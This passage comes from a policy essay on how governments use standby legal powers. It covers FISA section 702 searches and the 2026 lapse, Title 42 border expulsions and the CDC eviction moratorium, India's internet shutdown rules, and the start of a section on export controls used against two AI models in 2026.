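Section 702 lets the government collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American phone and internet companies. Like the phone records programme, it gave a legal basis to surveillance that President Bush had begun in 2001 without Congress, despite an exclusivity clause in FISA. It works in four steps:

1. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence ask the FISA court to approve the types of intelligence they want and the rules for handling it.
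2. Once the court agrees, intelligence officers choose the targets themselves, without a separate court order for each.
3. The government gives companies identifiers such as email addresses, and the companies have to hand over the communications.
4. The FBI, the CIA and other agencies search the data they receive.

The government may target only foreigners, but it also collects messages that Americans exchange with them. The FBI can then search its share of this data for an American's name or phone number without a warrant. That share covers only about 3 per cent of the targets, those relevant to the FBI's own full national security investigations.

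The official fact sheet *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* gives the yearly totals for FBI searches.

| Year to November | FBI searches for Americans' data | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | |
| 2023 | 57,094 | −52% |
| 2024 | 5,518 | −90% |
| 2025 | 7,413 | +34% |

These totals count each search term once, so ten searches for the same phone number count as one. If FBI staff run 50 searches as a batch and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. The totals therefore do not measure how many Americans the FBI looked up. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) reports that supporters and critics of the law disagree about what the totals show.

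The 2024 Act that renewed section 702 made searches harder. FBI systems may no longer search section 702 data by default, so staff have to choose to include it. They also have to write down a reason for each search for an American's data and get a supervisor or lawyer to approve the search. The Justice Department then audits every such search. The Act also banned most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

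The number of searches had halved before the Act passed, and the Act put into law some steps that the FBI had already taken. ODNI attributes the lower totals largely to technical and policy controls, and to caution among staff. The FBI kept its power to search without a warrant while the number of searches fell by more than 90 per cent, which is good evidence that ease of use matters. The fall does not show how many of the abandoned searches would have been useful.

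The same Act also widened section 702 by making more companies subject to the government's demands and adding international drug trafficking to the definition of foreign intelligence. The FISA court rejected the government's first application to collect intelligence on drugs in February 2025, then approved a revised version in April. Congress expanded the purpose of section 702 by an open vote, whereas the new reading of section 215 had come from a secret court.

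The agencies' case for section 702 is stronger than their case for the phone records programme. According to Michigan Public (2026), the government says more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on section 702 information. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who warned that losing section 702 would increase the risk to American forces. The agencies also say that searches for Americans can protect them, for instance by identifying victims of foreign hackers. In 2025 the FBI classed 786 search terms as mainly protective, and another 3,934 concerned people it was already investigating.

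The 60 per cent figure shows that the agencies use the data heavily, but not how much of the same information they could get in other ways. Outsiders can't check the figure.

### The 2026 lapse

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Republican leaders in the House tried to renew it for five years and then for 18 months, but both votes failed, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reports. Congress then extended it to 30 April. On 29 April the House passed a three-year renewal by 235 votes to 191, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). The next day Congress passed a second short extension instead, to 12 June.

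Many members of both parties wanted the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans' data. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that Democratic support collapsed after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political ally who worked in mortgage regulation, to lead the intelligence office temporarily. Another extension failed in the House on 11 June, and the law lapsed the next day for the first time since 2008.

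Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued before the law expired remain valid until their own end dates. The FISA court had approved another year of collection in March, so the government can continue until 17 March 2027, and companies must still cooperate. An expiry date on a statute has little short-term effect if orders made under it can last another year.

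Supporters began looking for a substitute before the law lapsed. On 6 June Senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the agencies identify other ways to collect the intelligence and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap.

If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate FISA order for each target after March. In 2025 it had 606 targets under such orders and 349,823 under section 702, so individual orders could replace only a small part of the programme. The NSA can also intercept foreigners' communications outside the United States without court approval, under a 1981 presidential order. That may replace some of the lost intelligence, but the order does not let the agencies make American companies hand over data.

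In November, intelligence officials urged Congress to restore section 702 of FISA. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports a plan to add it to the annual defence bill before Democrats take control of Congress in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of section 702, expects the new Congress to insist on a very different version. More than 25 civil society groups oppose adding it to the bill without a proper debate and want a warrant requirement. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that the law had still not been restored by 4 December.

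### Why the four powers fared differently

| Power | What the government must show | Recorded use | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 215 | Records are relevant to a security investigation | Bulk phone records, 2006–15; three orders in 2025 | Expired in 2020, except for older cases |
| Lone wolf | Probable cause that a foreigner is engaged in terrorism | None by November 2019 | Expired in 2020 |
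| Delayed notice | Grounds for a search, and a risk from immediate notice | Nearly 20,000 warrants in fiscal 2020 | Permanent |
| Section 702 | Target is a foreigner abroad, likely to provide foreign intelligence | 349,823 targets in 2025 | Expired in June 2026; collection continues |

Usefulness in routine work best explains how often officials used each power. Drug investigators often want to search a building without alerting the suspects, and intelligence officers read foreign messages every day. Few investigators ever met a suspect whom they could monitor only under the lone wolf provision. This suggests that a new power is more likely to be widely used if it also helps with problems that officials face every week.

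Broad wording made that spread possible. Section 213 covers every federal crime, so delayed-notice warrants could be used in drug cases, and the word "relevant" in section 215 had no clear limit. Stricter rules returned in 2020, and no orders are recorded under them from 2023 to 2025. Those rules cover few kinds of business and also require more evidence, so it is hard to say which limit matters more.

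The effort each use takes also affects how often a power is used. The fall in FBI searches is the best evidence, because the underlying power stayed in place. The thousands of national security letters fit the same pattern, since an agent can send one without going to court. High costs probably helped end the narrower phone records programme, but $100 million might have seemed reasonable if it had produced more than two new leads. The earlier bulk programme lasted far longer, although critics also doubted its value.

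Secrecy helps explain why the government's reading of section 215 survived so long. It lasted seven years while only the government argued before the FISA court, but only two more after Snowden made it public. Publicity has limited delayed-notice warrants much less. The courts have published yearly figures on them since 2007, and terrorism cases account for a tiny share, but Congress has never restricted the warrants to those cases.

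## Public health: the 1944 quarantine law during Covid-19

The Public Health Service Act of 1944 is the main US federal law on infectious disease. During the pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, based two of the government's most disputed measures on it. Section 265, often called Title 42 after the part of the legal code that contains it, lets the government stop people from entering the country to keep a disease out. The CDC used it to expel migrants at the border. Section 361 lets the government make regulations to stop disease from spreading between states, and the CDC used it to stop landlords from evicting tenants.

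Critics called both measures abuses of an emergency. That charge combines three questions with different answers: whether there was a real emergency, whether each measure addressed it, and whether the government would have acted without the statute.

### A border power from the cholera years

Congress created the border power in February 1893, a few months after ships from Hamburg brought cholera to New York harbour. The 1944 Act repealed the old law, as the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 42* record, but kept this power in similar words. CDC's *Control of Communicable Diseases; Foreign Quarantine* (2026) quotes the conditions for using it. Officials must find that there is a "serious danger" of a disease entering from a foreign country, and that arrivals from that country increase the danger so much that public health requires a suspension. The suspension can last as long as they think necessary,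 without a vote in Congress.

The 1944 Act required the president to approve the regulations for using this power. An executive order later gave that role to the health secretary (reprinted in U.S. Code, 2021), so one department now both writes and approves the rules.

President Hoover used the power in 1929 to restrict passengers from China and the Philippines during a meningitis outbreak. No president seems to have used it again for 91 years.

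Stephen Miller, President Trump's chief adviser on immigration, tried to revive the 1944 law before Covid-19. The Independent's *Trump aide tried to use disease to close borders before coronavirus outbreak* reports that he looked for evidence of illness among migrant caravans in 2018 and pushed to use public health powers in 2019, when mumps spread through detention centres. The government did not use section 265 on either occasion. The law's trigger may have provided some restraint, since neither the caravans nor the mumps outbreak was a convincing reason to close a border.

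### The March 2020 order

On 20 March 2020 CDC ordered the expulsion of people who arrived from Mexico or Canada without valid documents. Border agents could send them back without the usual chance to ask for asylum. The order was to last 30 days, but CDC soon extended it indefinitely.

The idea did not come from CDC's scientists. CBS News' *Trump officials prepare plans to revive Title 42 policy to expel migrants* reports that they opposed the order because they thought it had no basis in public health. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, cites press reports that Vice President Mike Pence called CDC's director in early March and told him to use the power. American Oversight's *Anti-Immigration Opportunism in the Coronavirus Response* describes emails from the week before the order that show Miller coordinating the effort.

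The emergency was real, whatever Miller's motives. The best argument for the order is that border stations held people in crowded cells, where the virus could infect both migrants and staff. But the virus was already spreading inside the United States, and citizens, lorry drivers and others with valid papers could still cross. Expulsion also carried almost no legal penalty, so many people tried again, and each attempt brought them back into contact with agents. CNN's *Trump administration expected to issue public health order to restrict immigration* (2025) puts the total at nearly 3 million expulsions, which counts some people more than once.

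More than four-fifths of the expulsions took place under President Biden, who had criticised Trump's border policies. His administration exempted children travelling alone but kept applying the order to most other migrants while illegal crossings reached record levels. It reopened the land borders to vaccinated foreign visitors in November 2021 and stopped requiring Covid tests from air passengers in June 2022. By then the order was mainly a tool for managing migration, a clear case of mission creep.

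CDC announced in April 2022 that the order was no longer necessary. A group of states sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana kept the order in force because CDC had not asked for public comment before ending it, though CDC had not asked for comment before issuing it either. In November another judge struck the order down, finding that CDC had failed to consider less harmful measures, but the Supreme Court left it in place while the states tried to defend it. Justice Neil Gorsuch objected that "the current border crisis is not a COVID crisis". The order ended on 11 May 2023.

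In March 2022, while the order was still in force, an appeals court held that the government could use it to expel families, but not to places where they would face persecution or torture.

It is harder to say what would have happened without section 265. The Trump and Biden administrations both wanted to limit crossings and would probably have found some way to do so, but with fewer immediate expulsions. Trump had tried to restrict asylum by other means, and courts had blocked some of those attempts, so the health law probably let him go further in 2020 than he otherwise could have. When the order ended, Biden's administration replaced it with a rule that made most people who crossed illegally ineligible for asylum.

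Events in 2025 support this view. In February, CBS News obtained plans for a new order that cited tuberculosis. Agents were then recording fewer than 300 illegal crossings a day. Andrews, writing for a Harvard health law centre, objected that there was no public health emergency. The government seems never to have issued the order, which the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Trump administration to issue public health order to restrict immigration* still lists only as "reported". The government had little need for it, because Trump was already turning people away without letting them claim asylum. He was using section 212(f) of the immigration law, which lets a president bar foreigners whose entry would be "detrimental".

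### The return of section 265 for Ebola

The government used section 265 again in May 2026, after Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo and spread to Uganda. On 18 May, the day the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, CDC barred most foreigners who had been in Congo, Uganda or South Sudan in the previous 21 days. The order exempted green card holders, who are permanent residents of the United States. Four days later, CDC's *Update on Title 42 Order* (2026) announced a new rule removing the exemption.

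This emergency was real too. The Federal Register's *Order Under Sections 362 and 365 of the Public Health Service Act* (2026) reports 1,873 confirmed cases and 672 deaths in Congo by 12 July, and no approved vaccine exists for this strain. The measure also suits the disease better than the 2020 order suited Covid-19. An infected person can travel without symptoms for up to three weeks, so airport checks may miss the infection. CDC argues that fewer arrivals allow its staff to monitor returning citizens more closely.

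Even so, the restrictions go further than earlier ones. KFF's *New Ebola Quarantine Rule Bars Entry of Noncitizens, Including Green Card Holders* (2026) explains that during past Ebola outbreaks the United States checked travellers' temperatures, asked about symptoms and sent arrivals through selected airports, but did not bar foreigners. South Sudan had no confirmed cases when CDC listed it. IANS's *US extends health entry rule for green-card holders* (2026) reports that Uganda had contained its outbreak by November, but CDC kept both countries on the list because infected people might still cross from Congo. CDC declined to assess travellers individually, saying this would be harder with its existing staff.

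CDC has renewed the entry order repeatedly, most recently on 10 November. The rule on green card holders had a six-month sunset, but CDC extended it as that date approached, and Hindustan Times' *US extends public health rule allowing entry restrictions on green card holders* (2026) gives the new end date as 25 May 2027. In October, CDC also ordered everyone flying to the United States from abroad to sign a statement that they have not been in Congo in the previous 21 days, and the order has been in force since the end of 3 November. CDC's *Requirement for Attestation by All Persons Traveling by Air* (2026) describes the overall risk to Americans as low. This is consistent with the "serious danger" that section 265 requires, since a case could easily arrive and still infect few people, but it suggests that officials can meet that requirement without expecting an epidemic at home.

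The government would very likely have barred most of these travellers without section 265. In January 2020 Trump used section 212(f) to keep out foreigners who had recently been in China, though he exempted green card holders. Section 265's main addition in 2026 was therefore the ban on green card holders. CDC's regulations don't let it bar citizens in this way, but the government still delayed their return. Hunnicutt (2026), in *US to block citizens in Congo from immediate travel home, citing Ebola*, reports that the government put Americans leaving Congo on a "do-not-board" list until they had spent 21 days in a third country.

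After 91 years without using the power, the government used section 265 twice in just over six years. Precedent is a plausible reason, because the 2020 order left behind a regulation and a procedure, which CDC used within hours the second time. Trump did not use the power during his first term against a large Ebola outbreak in Congo that began in 2018 and lasted nearly two years. The president was the same, but the disease was not fully comparable, because doctors had an effective vaccine against the 2018 strain. KFF warns that the new rule gives CDC a standing authority to bar any noncitizen quickly in future emergencies.

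### The eviction moratorium

Section 361 is, strictly speaking, an ordinary power rather than a standby power. It lets officials make the regulations they judge "necessary" to stop disease from spreading between states, without a declaration of emergency. It also has no long history of disuse, since federal agencies have relied on it for ordinary regulations, including a ban on selling small turtles, which can carry salmonella.

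In September 2020 CDC used it to stop landlords across the country from evicting tenants who could not pay their rent. The Congressional Research Service's *Scope of CDC Authority Under Section 361* calls this the broadest use of the section up to then. CDC's reasoning had four steps:

1. Tenants who lose their homes often move in with relatives or go to shelters.
2. Covid-19 spreads easily in crowded homes and shelters.
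3. Some of these tenants move to another state and may take the virus with them.
4. A ban on evictions is therefore "necessary" to stop the disease from spreading between states.

Congress and CDC took turns in protecting tenants.

| Period | Basis for the moratorium |
|---|---|
| March to July 2020 | Act of Congress, for housing with federal support |
| September to December 2020 | CDC order, nationwide |
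| January 2021 | Congress extends CDC's order by a month |
| February to July 2021 | CDC extends the order three times |
| 3 to 26 August 2021 | New CDC order for counties with high transmission |

In June 2021 the Supreme Court let the moratorium continue by five votes to four. Justice Kavanaugh, who cast the deciding vote, thought CDC had exceeded its powers but left the order in place because it was due to expire in a few weeks. He wrote that any further extension would need a new law. Congress did not pass one, but CDC still issued the August order. Biden acknowledged that most of the constitutional scholars consulted expected it to fail in court, but said the case would at least give officials time to hand out rental aid that Congress had already approved. Canada's ministers also went ahead in 2022 knowing that their legal basis was weak.

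The Supreme Court ended the moratorium on 26 August by a 6–3 vote. Section 361 lists examples of what officials may do, such as fumigating buildings and destroying infected animals, and the majority read these examples as limiting the general power. Those measures act directly on a source of infection, while an eviction ban affects the disease only indirectly. The majority asked whether CDC's reading would also let it order free grocery deliveries or free internet access to keep people at home. It also wanted clear permission from Congress for a measure of such economic importance. Roberts later showed the same distrust of new uses of old statutes in the tariff case.

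The three dissenting justices had a reasonable case. The law's list of examples ends with "other measures", and nothing in the text clearly excludes housing. Congress also seemed to accept CDC's reading in December 2020, when it extended the order, which a note in the U.S. Code describes as issued "under section 361". But a one-month extension is weak evidence that Congress approved of an indefinite power.

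Nobody disputed that the pandemic was an emergency, and there is some evidence that eviction bans slowed the virus. Kathryn Leifheit and colleagues (2021) compared states that lifted their own bans in 2020 with states that kept them, and linked ending the bans to about 433,700 extra cases and 10,700 extra deaths. They adjusted for mask rules and stay-at-home orders, but states that lifted eviction bans early may have been less cautious in ways harder to measure. By August 2021 the moratorium also had an economic purpose, protecting tenants until the rental aid reached them.

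Without section 361, most tenants would have had no federal protection for most of that year. Congress had let its first moratorium lapse, and it explicitly approved CDC's order for only one month. Many states had their own bans, but these varied widely. However, CDC's order may have made Congress less likely to act, because legislators could avoid a difficult vote while the agency protected tenants. That makes the effect of the power hard to measure.

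Canaparo and Larkin (2023), in *The Constitution and Emergencies*, exclude the moratorium from their study of emergency powers because the CDC claimed that it could have acted without a declared emergency. They are right that the moratorium did not legally rely on an emergency power, but the case still matters to anyone drafting a standby power, because if legislators refuse to write one, officials may look for authority in a broad ordinary law with no trigger, sunset or required vote.

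A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, wanted Congress to settle the matter by rewriting the law. Its report, *Improving the CDC Quarantine Station Network's Response to Emerging Threats* (2022), argues that the CDC needs ample authority and that the 1944 Act is out of date.

### A model law for the states

States hold most public health powers in the United States, and many of them prepared for emergencies after letters containing anthrax killed five people in autumn 2001. At CDC's request, lawyers at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities wrote the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act, which any state could adopt. Once a governor declares a public health emergency under the Model Act, officials can quarantine people, isolate those who refuse vaccination or treatment, ration medicines and take over hospitals. The emergency ends after 30 days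 unless the governor renews it, and the legislature can end it by a majority vote in both chambers.

The law professor Lawrence Gostin, who led the drafting of the Model Act, argued that existing state laws were old, inconsistent and often silent on the rights of people in quarantine. In a crisis, he argued, officials would either hesitate or rely on vague powers. The Model Act set clearer conditions and gave people in quarantine a court hearing. Gostin's case is a version of the argument that governments will act anyway, so it is better to write the limits beforehand.

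George Annas, a professor of health law at Boston University, replied in 2002 that the 2001 attacks had revealed no shortage of legal power. Doctors had volunteered, and people who feared exposure had looked for treatment. He warned that threats of force would make people distrust and avoid health officials, and he objected to the legal immunity the Model Act gave those officials.

The first weeks of Covid-19 support Annas's view of cooperation. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson (2021) used mobile phone data to compare nearby areas with different rules, and found that visits to businesses fell by 60 per cent, of which legal restrictions explained only 7 percentage points. Most people stayed away because they were afraid of the virus. But cooperation weakened as the pandemic went on, and voluntary caution does little to protect people whose neighbours or employers refuse to be cautious.

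By July 2006, 38 states and the District of Columbia had passed laws with provisions taken from the Model Act or closely related to it. The drafters' own research centre made this count, which included states that had copied only a small part of the Act.

No study seems to have compared the 2020 responses of states that had adopted the Model Act with those of states that had not. Counting emergency declarations would not help, because all 50 governors had declared an emergency by mid-March. Stay-at-home orders varied more, but politics seems to explain much of the variation. Christopher Adolph and colleagues (2021) found that states with Republican governors were slower to introduce social distancing rules, after allowing for the spread of the virus. Oklahoma, for instance, had passed a law based on the Model Act in 2003. Its Republican governor activated the law in April 2020 but never ordered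 the whole population to stay at home.

Michigan's experience suggests that the choice of statute matters less than critics of the Model Act feared. The state's government, like Britain's, had several laws to choose from. In April 2020 the legislature refused to extend the emergency that Governor Gretchen Whitmer had declared under a 1976 law. She then relied on a 1945 law that had no time limit and needed no legislative vote. In October the state's highest court ruled that the 1945 law gave the governor too much power. Within days the health department reissued many of the same restrictions under a third law, the public health code.

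### State legislatures take powers back

Many state legislatures then reduced these powers. Kaiser Health News counted at least 26 states that had passed laws limiting public health powers by September 2021. At least 16 had restricted officials' ability to order masks, quarantine or isolation. Pennsylvania's voters amended the state constitution so that a governor's disaster declaration lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. Ohio's legislature overrode the Republican governor's veto to give itself the power to cancel health orders.

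These laws are good evidence against the strict ratchet theory, since emergency powers shrank soon after governments had used them heavily. They also suggest that overusing emergency powers can lead to losing them, a risk officials may not consider during a crisis. Some of the new limits, such as a deadline for a vote, would suit almost any emergency, but others ban particular measures for every disease, including ones much deadlier than Covid-19.

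Congress imposed no similar limits on section 265. The states' backlash was largely against rules that restricted their own voters, whereas the border power mainly affects people who can't vote.

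## India: rules for shutting down the internet

An Indian state government can cut off a district's mobile internet just by sending an order to a few private operators, which hold government licences, control the network equipment and can comply at once. Governments in India imposed 65 shutdowns in 2025, more than in any other democracy, according to Vision IAS's *India recorded 65 internet shutdowns in 2025, highest among democracies* (2026).

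### Shutdowns under a general public-order law

Until 2017 officials mostly shut down the internet under section 144 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, a law for preventing disorder that does not mention telecommunications. It let a magistrate, here an administrative official rather than a judge, tell anyone to stop doing something if the order was likely to prevent a riot, a danger to life or "annoyance" to a person at work. An order lasted up to two months, and the state government could extend it by six more.

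In August 2015 riots broke out in Gujarat during a campaign by the Patel community for reserved jobs and college places. Officials cut off mobile internet for six days in most of the state, and for longer in two cities. The Centre for Internet & Society reports that the police blamed rumours and the use of WhatsApp to gather crowds.

A law student challenged the ban, arguing that officials should have used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which allows the government to block particular websites. The Gujarat High Court rejected this argument in *Gaurav Sureshbhai Vyas v. State of Gujarat* (2015). The judges thought officials should normally decide how to control a riot, and that cutting off mobile data might work better than blocking many sites one by one. They also noted that fixed broadband had stayed on.

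India's Supreme Court dismissed the student's appeal in February 2016. Bar and Bench's *Mobile internet can be banned under S.144 CrPC* reports that his lawyer argued that the Telegraph Act of 1885 dealt specifically with such situations and should override the general law, but the judges replied that the two powers could exist side by side. Officials could therefore keep using the general law instead of the more specific one.

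### The 2017 rules

In August 2017 the central government issued rules for shutdowns under the Telegraph Act. The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* (2017) set out this procedure:

1. There must be a public emergency, or the shutdown must be in the interest of public safety. Under the Act, officials must also consider it "necessary or expedient" for a purpose such as national security, public order or preventing incitement to crime.
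2. The home secretary, the senior civil servant in the central or state home department, signs the order and gives reasons. If this is not feasible, an authorised officer of high rank can sign instead, but the order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours.
3. A senior police officer sends the order to a contact person, whom every operator must appoint in each area it serves.
4. A review committee of three top officials meets within five working days and records whether the order complies with the Act.

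The rules took the decision to order a shutdown away from local magistrates and gave it to one senior official in each government. Nobody could order one in any other way.

In other respects the 2017 rules were looser than section 144. They set no time limit and did not explicitly empower the review committee to cancel an order. The Telegraph Act defines neither "public emergency" nor "public safety", so the government that wants a shutdown also decides whether the legal conditions for it have been met. The reviewers work for that same government. Officials defended the arrangement by pointing out that each state's committee includes the law secretary, who is usually a judge.

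In Jammu and Kashmir, a region with a long-running insurgency, the exception for urgent cases became the usual way to order a shutdown. Its government reported 93 orders after January 2020, and 76 of them confirmed shutdowns that a lower-ranking officer had already ordered.

### The Kashmir judgment and the 2024 rules

In August 2019 the authorities cut off communications in Kashmir as the central government ended the region's special constitutional status. Anuradha Bhasin, a newspaper editor, challenged the shutdown. The Supreme Court of India (2020) ruled in January 2020 that the constitution protects free speech and trade over the internet, and that any shutdown must be proportionate. Officials must have a legitimate aim, consider alternatives and choose the least restrictive one. A shutdown must cover only the area and last only as long as the situation requires.

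The government had told the court that it lacked the technology to block some sites and leave others open. The judges replied that accepting this argument would give the government a "free pass" to impose a complete shutdown every time. They banned indefinite shutdowns, required a review every seven working days and told officials to publish all orders so that people could challenge them.

But the court left it to the government to review its own orders in Kashmir. Fast mobile internet there stayed off for 18 months in all, until 2021, according to Global Voices' *India's internet shutdown crisis* (2025).

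In November 2020 the government limited each order to 15 days. Parliament replaced the Telegraph Act in 2023 but kept the same two grounds in the new law (Agrawal, *Any order suspending telecom services must be public*, 2024). The Department of Telecommunications then wrote much of the judgment into law in its *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*.

| | Section 144 | 2017 rules as issued | 2024 rules |
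|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders | Magistrate | Home secretary | Home secretary |
| Time limit | Two months, extendable | None | 15 days per order |
| Publication of orders | Not specifically required | Not required | Required |
| Alternatives | No duty to consider them | No duty to consider them | Officials must consider other reasonable means |
| Who can cancel an order | Magistrate or state government | Rules do not say | Review committee |

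The review committees still consist entirely of officials, and the rules do not require them to publish their findings. PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review* warned that this gap in the draft rules might conflict with the 2020 judgment.

A government can also easily get around the 15-day limit by issuing a new order when the old one expires. During ethnic violence in Manipur in 2023, the state government used 44 separate orders to keep one shutdown going, with a break of only three days.

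Officials can still use the general public-order law for related restrictions. In December 2025 officials in Jammu and Kashmir used its successor, section 163 of a new criminal code, to ban unauthorised VPNs for two months. VPNs are programs that can get around website blocks. The police reportedly penalised about 800 users.

### Exams, petty crime and missing records

The parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology examined the 2017 rules in *Suspension of Telecom Services/Internet and Its Impact* (December 2021). It criticised state governments for reportedly using shutdowns for routine policing and administration, including to stop cheating in exams and deal with local crime. In September 2021, for instance, Rajasthan cut off mobile internet in several districts while candidates took a test for teaching jobs. Shutdowns to prevent cheating are clear cases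 of premature use, since a risk of cheating is not a public emergency and exam staff can search candidates for phones.

The committee also found that neither the central telecommunications department nor the Home Ministry kept records of shutdowns that states had ordered. Neither could say whether states still used section 144, how often reviewers had objected to an order, or whether every state had set up a review committee, which Delhi had not done.

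Officials said that policing is a matter for the states. The committee was not persuaded, because the central government already collects figures on communal riots, which state police also handle. The committee asked for a public database of every shutdown, with the reasons and the reviewers' decisions.

The government refused, arguing that a database was unnecessary now that states had to publish their orders. The Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Action Taken by the Government on the Observations/Recommendations of the Committee* (2023) repeated the request. Published orders help people bring court cases, but they are a poor substitute for a database if nobody checks that states publish them all.

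### Counting the shutdowns

Outside groups have tried to supply the missing data. The Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC), a legal organisation in Delhi, has figures going back to 2012. Access Now, an international digital rights group, began tracking shutdowns worldwide in 2016.

| Period | Shutdowns in India | Counted by |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3 | SFLC |
| 2012 to mid-2017 | 79 | SFLC |
| 2019 | 106 | SFLC |
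| 2020 | 83 (early count) | SFLC |
| 2022 | 77 | SFLC |
| 2023 | 96 | SFLC |
| 2024 | 60 | SFLC |
| 2025 | 65 | Access Now |

The total of 79 comes from Human Rights Watch, the 2019 figure from IndiaSpend's *100 Internet Shutdowns In A Year Not A Good Sign*, and the 2020 figure from FactChecker's *Internet Shutdowns In India Increases 27 Times Since 2012*. The 2024 figure comes from Newslaundry's *In 2024, Haryana and Manipur turned off internet for nearly 1,700 hours* (2025). Both groups recorded more than 130 shutdowns in 2018, the first full year under the new rules.

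The Software Freedom Law Center (SFLC) and Access Now count shutdowns differently. SFLC's *Let The Net Work* (2022) includes only cases in which a government disables "the internet as a whole" in some area, and it relies on news, published orders, reports from the public and freedom of information requests. Access Now also uses technical measurements and includes blocks on single platforms such as WhatsApp. SFLC's count of 60 for 2024 and Access Now's count of 65 for 2025 therefore don't show that shutdowns increased. Access Now's latest annual report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), describes India's 2025 total as the lowest since 2017.

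Shutdown totals also depend heavily on choices such as whether to count Manipur's 44 orders as one shutdown or 44. Internet Society's *Tracking Internet Shutdown, 2019—2025* found 916 shutdowns worldwide in seven years, nearly half of them in India. Access Now found 906 in just the last three of those years.

### Whether the 2017 rules increased use

SFLC counted an average of about 14 shutdowns a year from 2012 to mid-2017 and about 100 a year from then to the end of 2024, for a total of 848. At first sight, the rules seem to have increased shutdowns about sevenfold.

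But the increase began before the rules. SFLC.in's *Internet Switch*, an early count, lists only about seven complete shutdowns from 2013 to 2015. Even if it missed some, most of the 79 must have come in 2016 and the first half of 2017, when officials were still using section 144. The government said it issued the rules to streamline an existing practice.

Mobile internet was also spreading quickly. In September 2016 a new operator, Reliance Jio, began offering very cheap data, and the number of internet subscribers rose from about 390 million at the end of that year to about 720 million three years later. Cutting off mobile data in a rural district would have achieved little in 2012, when few people there used it.

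Unrest also explains much of the use of shutdowns. Outlook India's *How Frequent Are Internet Shutdowns In India* reports that 433 of the 805 shutdowns SFLC had recorded by then were in Jammu and Kashmir. Kerala, a state of more than 30 million people, told the parliamentary committee that it had not used the 2017 rules. Both governments had the same power, so the difference must come from local conditions and how officials chose to respond to them.

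The rules therefore seem mainly to have formalised a growing practice without restraining it. They may also have increased shutdowns by giving officials clearer legal authority and a contact person at every operator. Separating these effects would require monthly records from each state, which the central government does not collect. Comparing shutdowns before and after the 2017 rules cannot show what officials would do without any standby power, because they already had one in section 144.

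Later restrictions are also hard to link to changes in use. SFLC recorded 96 shutdowns in 2023, three years after the Supreme Court's judgment. The number fell to 60 in 2024, but most of that fall happened before the stricter rules took effect in November.

### The effect of being ready to switch off

India's telecom operators were already able to shut down services before 2017. Their licences let the government suspend a service in the public interest, and officials do not have to enter a building or seize equipment to do so. Some proposed laws would require AI companies to build a similar shutdown capability.

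The officials who order a shutdown also suffer little of the harm it causes. A trade body for mobile operators estimated that its members lose 24.5 million rupees an hour in each affected service area. Shops that take payments by phone also lose money, and students can miss exam registration deadlines.

Technical readiness also affects which measure officials choose. The telecommunications department told the parliamentary committee that it can block websites with fixed addresses, but apps hosted in the cloud are hard to block because they keep moving between servers. Shutting off all internet access is easier, although it harms far more people. But officials can make shutdowns more precise if they plan for them. Bihar's procedure, for example, keeps government networks, banking and the railways online.

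Having shutdown rules in place mainly makes a shutdown quick and easy enough for officials to consider it for minor problems such as exam cheating. The rules do not lead to shutdowns on their own, as Kerala's record shows.

### Whether shutdowns reduce violence

The government's case for shutdowns is strongest during a riot. A false rumour can reach thousands of phones before the police can correct it, and a mob can use the same apps to choose its next target. A Home Ministry official told the parliamentary committee that shutdowns stop inflammatory messages and that preventing a larger harm is "well worth the trouble". The official called this a slightly subjective estimate based on experience, and said the government used shutdowns only in "the rarest of rare cases". The department said that calls and text messages usually continue to work.

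The shutdown counts from SFLC and Access Now are hard to reconcile with "rarest of rare". Neither ministry had studied whether shutdowns reduce violence or whether the internet makes riots more likely.

The researcher Jan Rydzak did study the question, using data on protests in India. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian campaign group, told the committee that the study found shutdowns failed to calm protests and often encouraged violent ones. The proposed explanation is that a riot needs much less communication than a peaceful march, which takes organisation.

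This finding seriously weakens the government's argument but does not disprove it. Officials tend to order shutdowns where they expect violence, so some of the violence that follows would probably have happened anyway. An average across many protests could also hide a few cases in which a short shutdown stopped a dangerous rumour. In 2021 the committee recommended that the government commission its own study, and in 2023 it rejected the government's reply and repeated the recommendation.

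## Export controls and the June 2026 order against two AI models

Unlike India, which has rules for shutting down the internet, the United States has no law written for shutting down an AI model. In June 2026, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to force a leading AI company to withdraw two models. Export controls limit the goods and technology that companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. Most export licensing is routine, but some provisions work like standby powers because officials can use them to impose a new restriction immediately when they find a security risk.

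### Emergencies in place of an expired law

Congress passed its first comprehensive peacetime export control law in 1949. It gave that law and its successors expiry dates, and from the 1970s it often let them lapse, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). When the 1969 Act lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Later presidents relied on the economic emergency law of 1977, which was the legal basis for the whole system from 1994 to 2018, apart from ten months when Congress revived the old statute.

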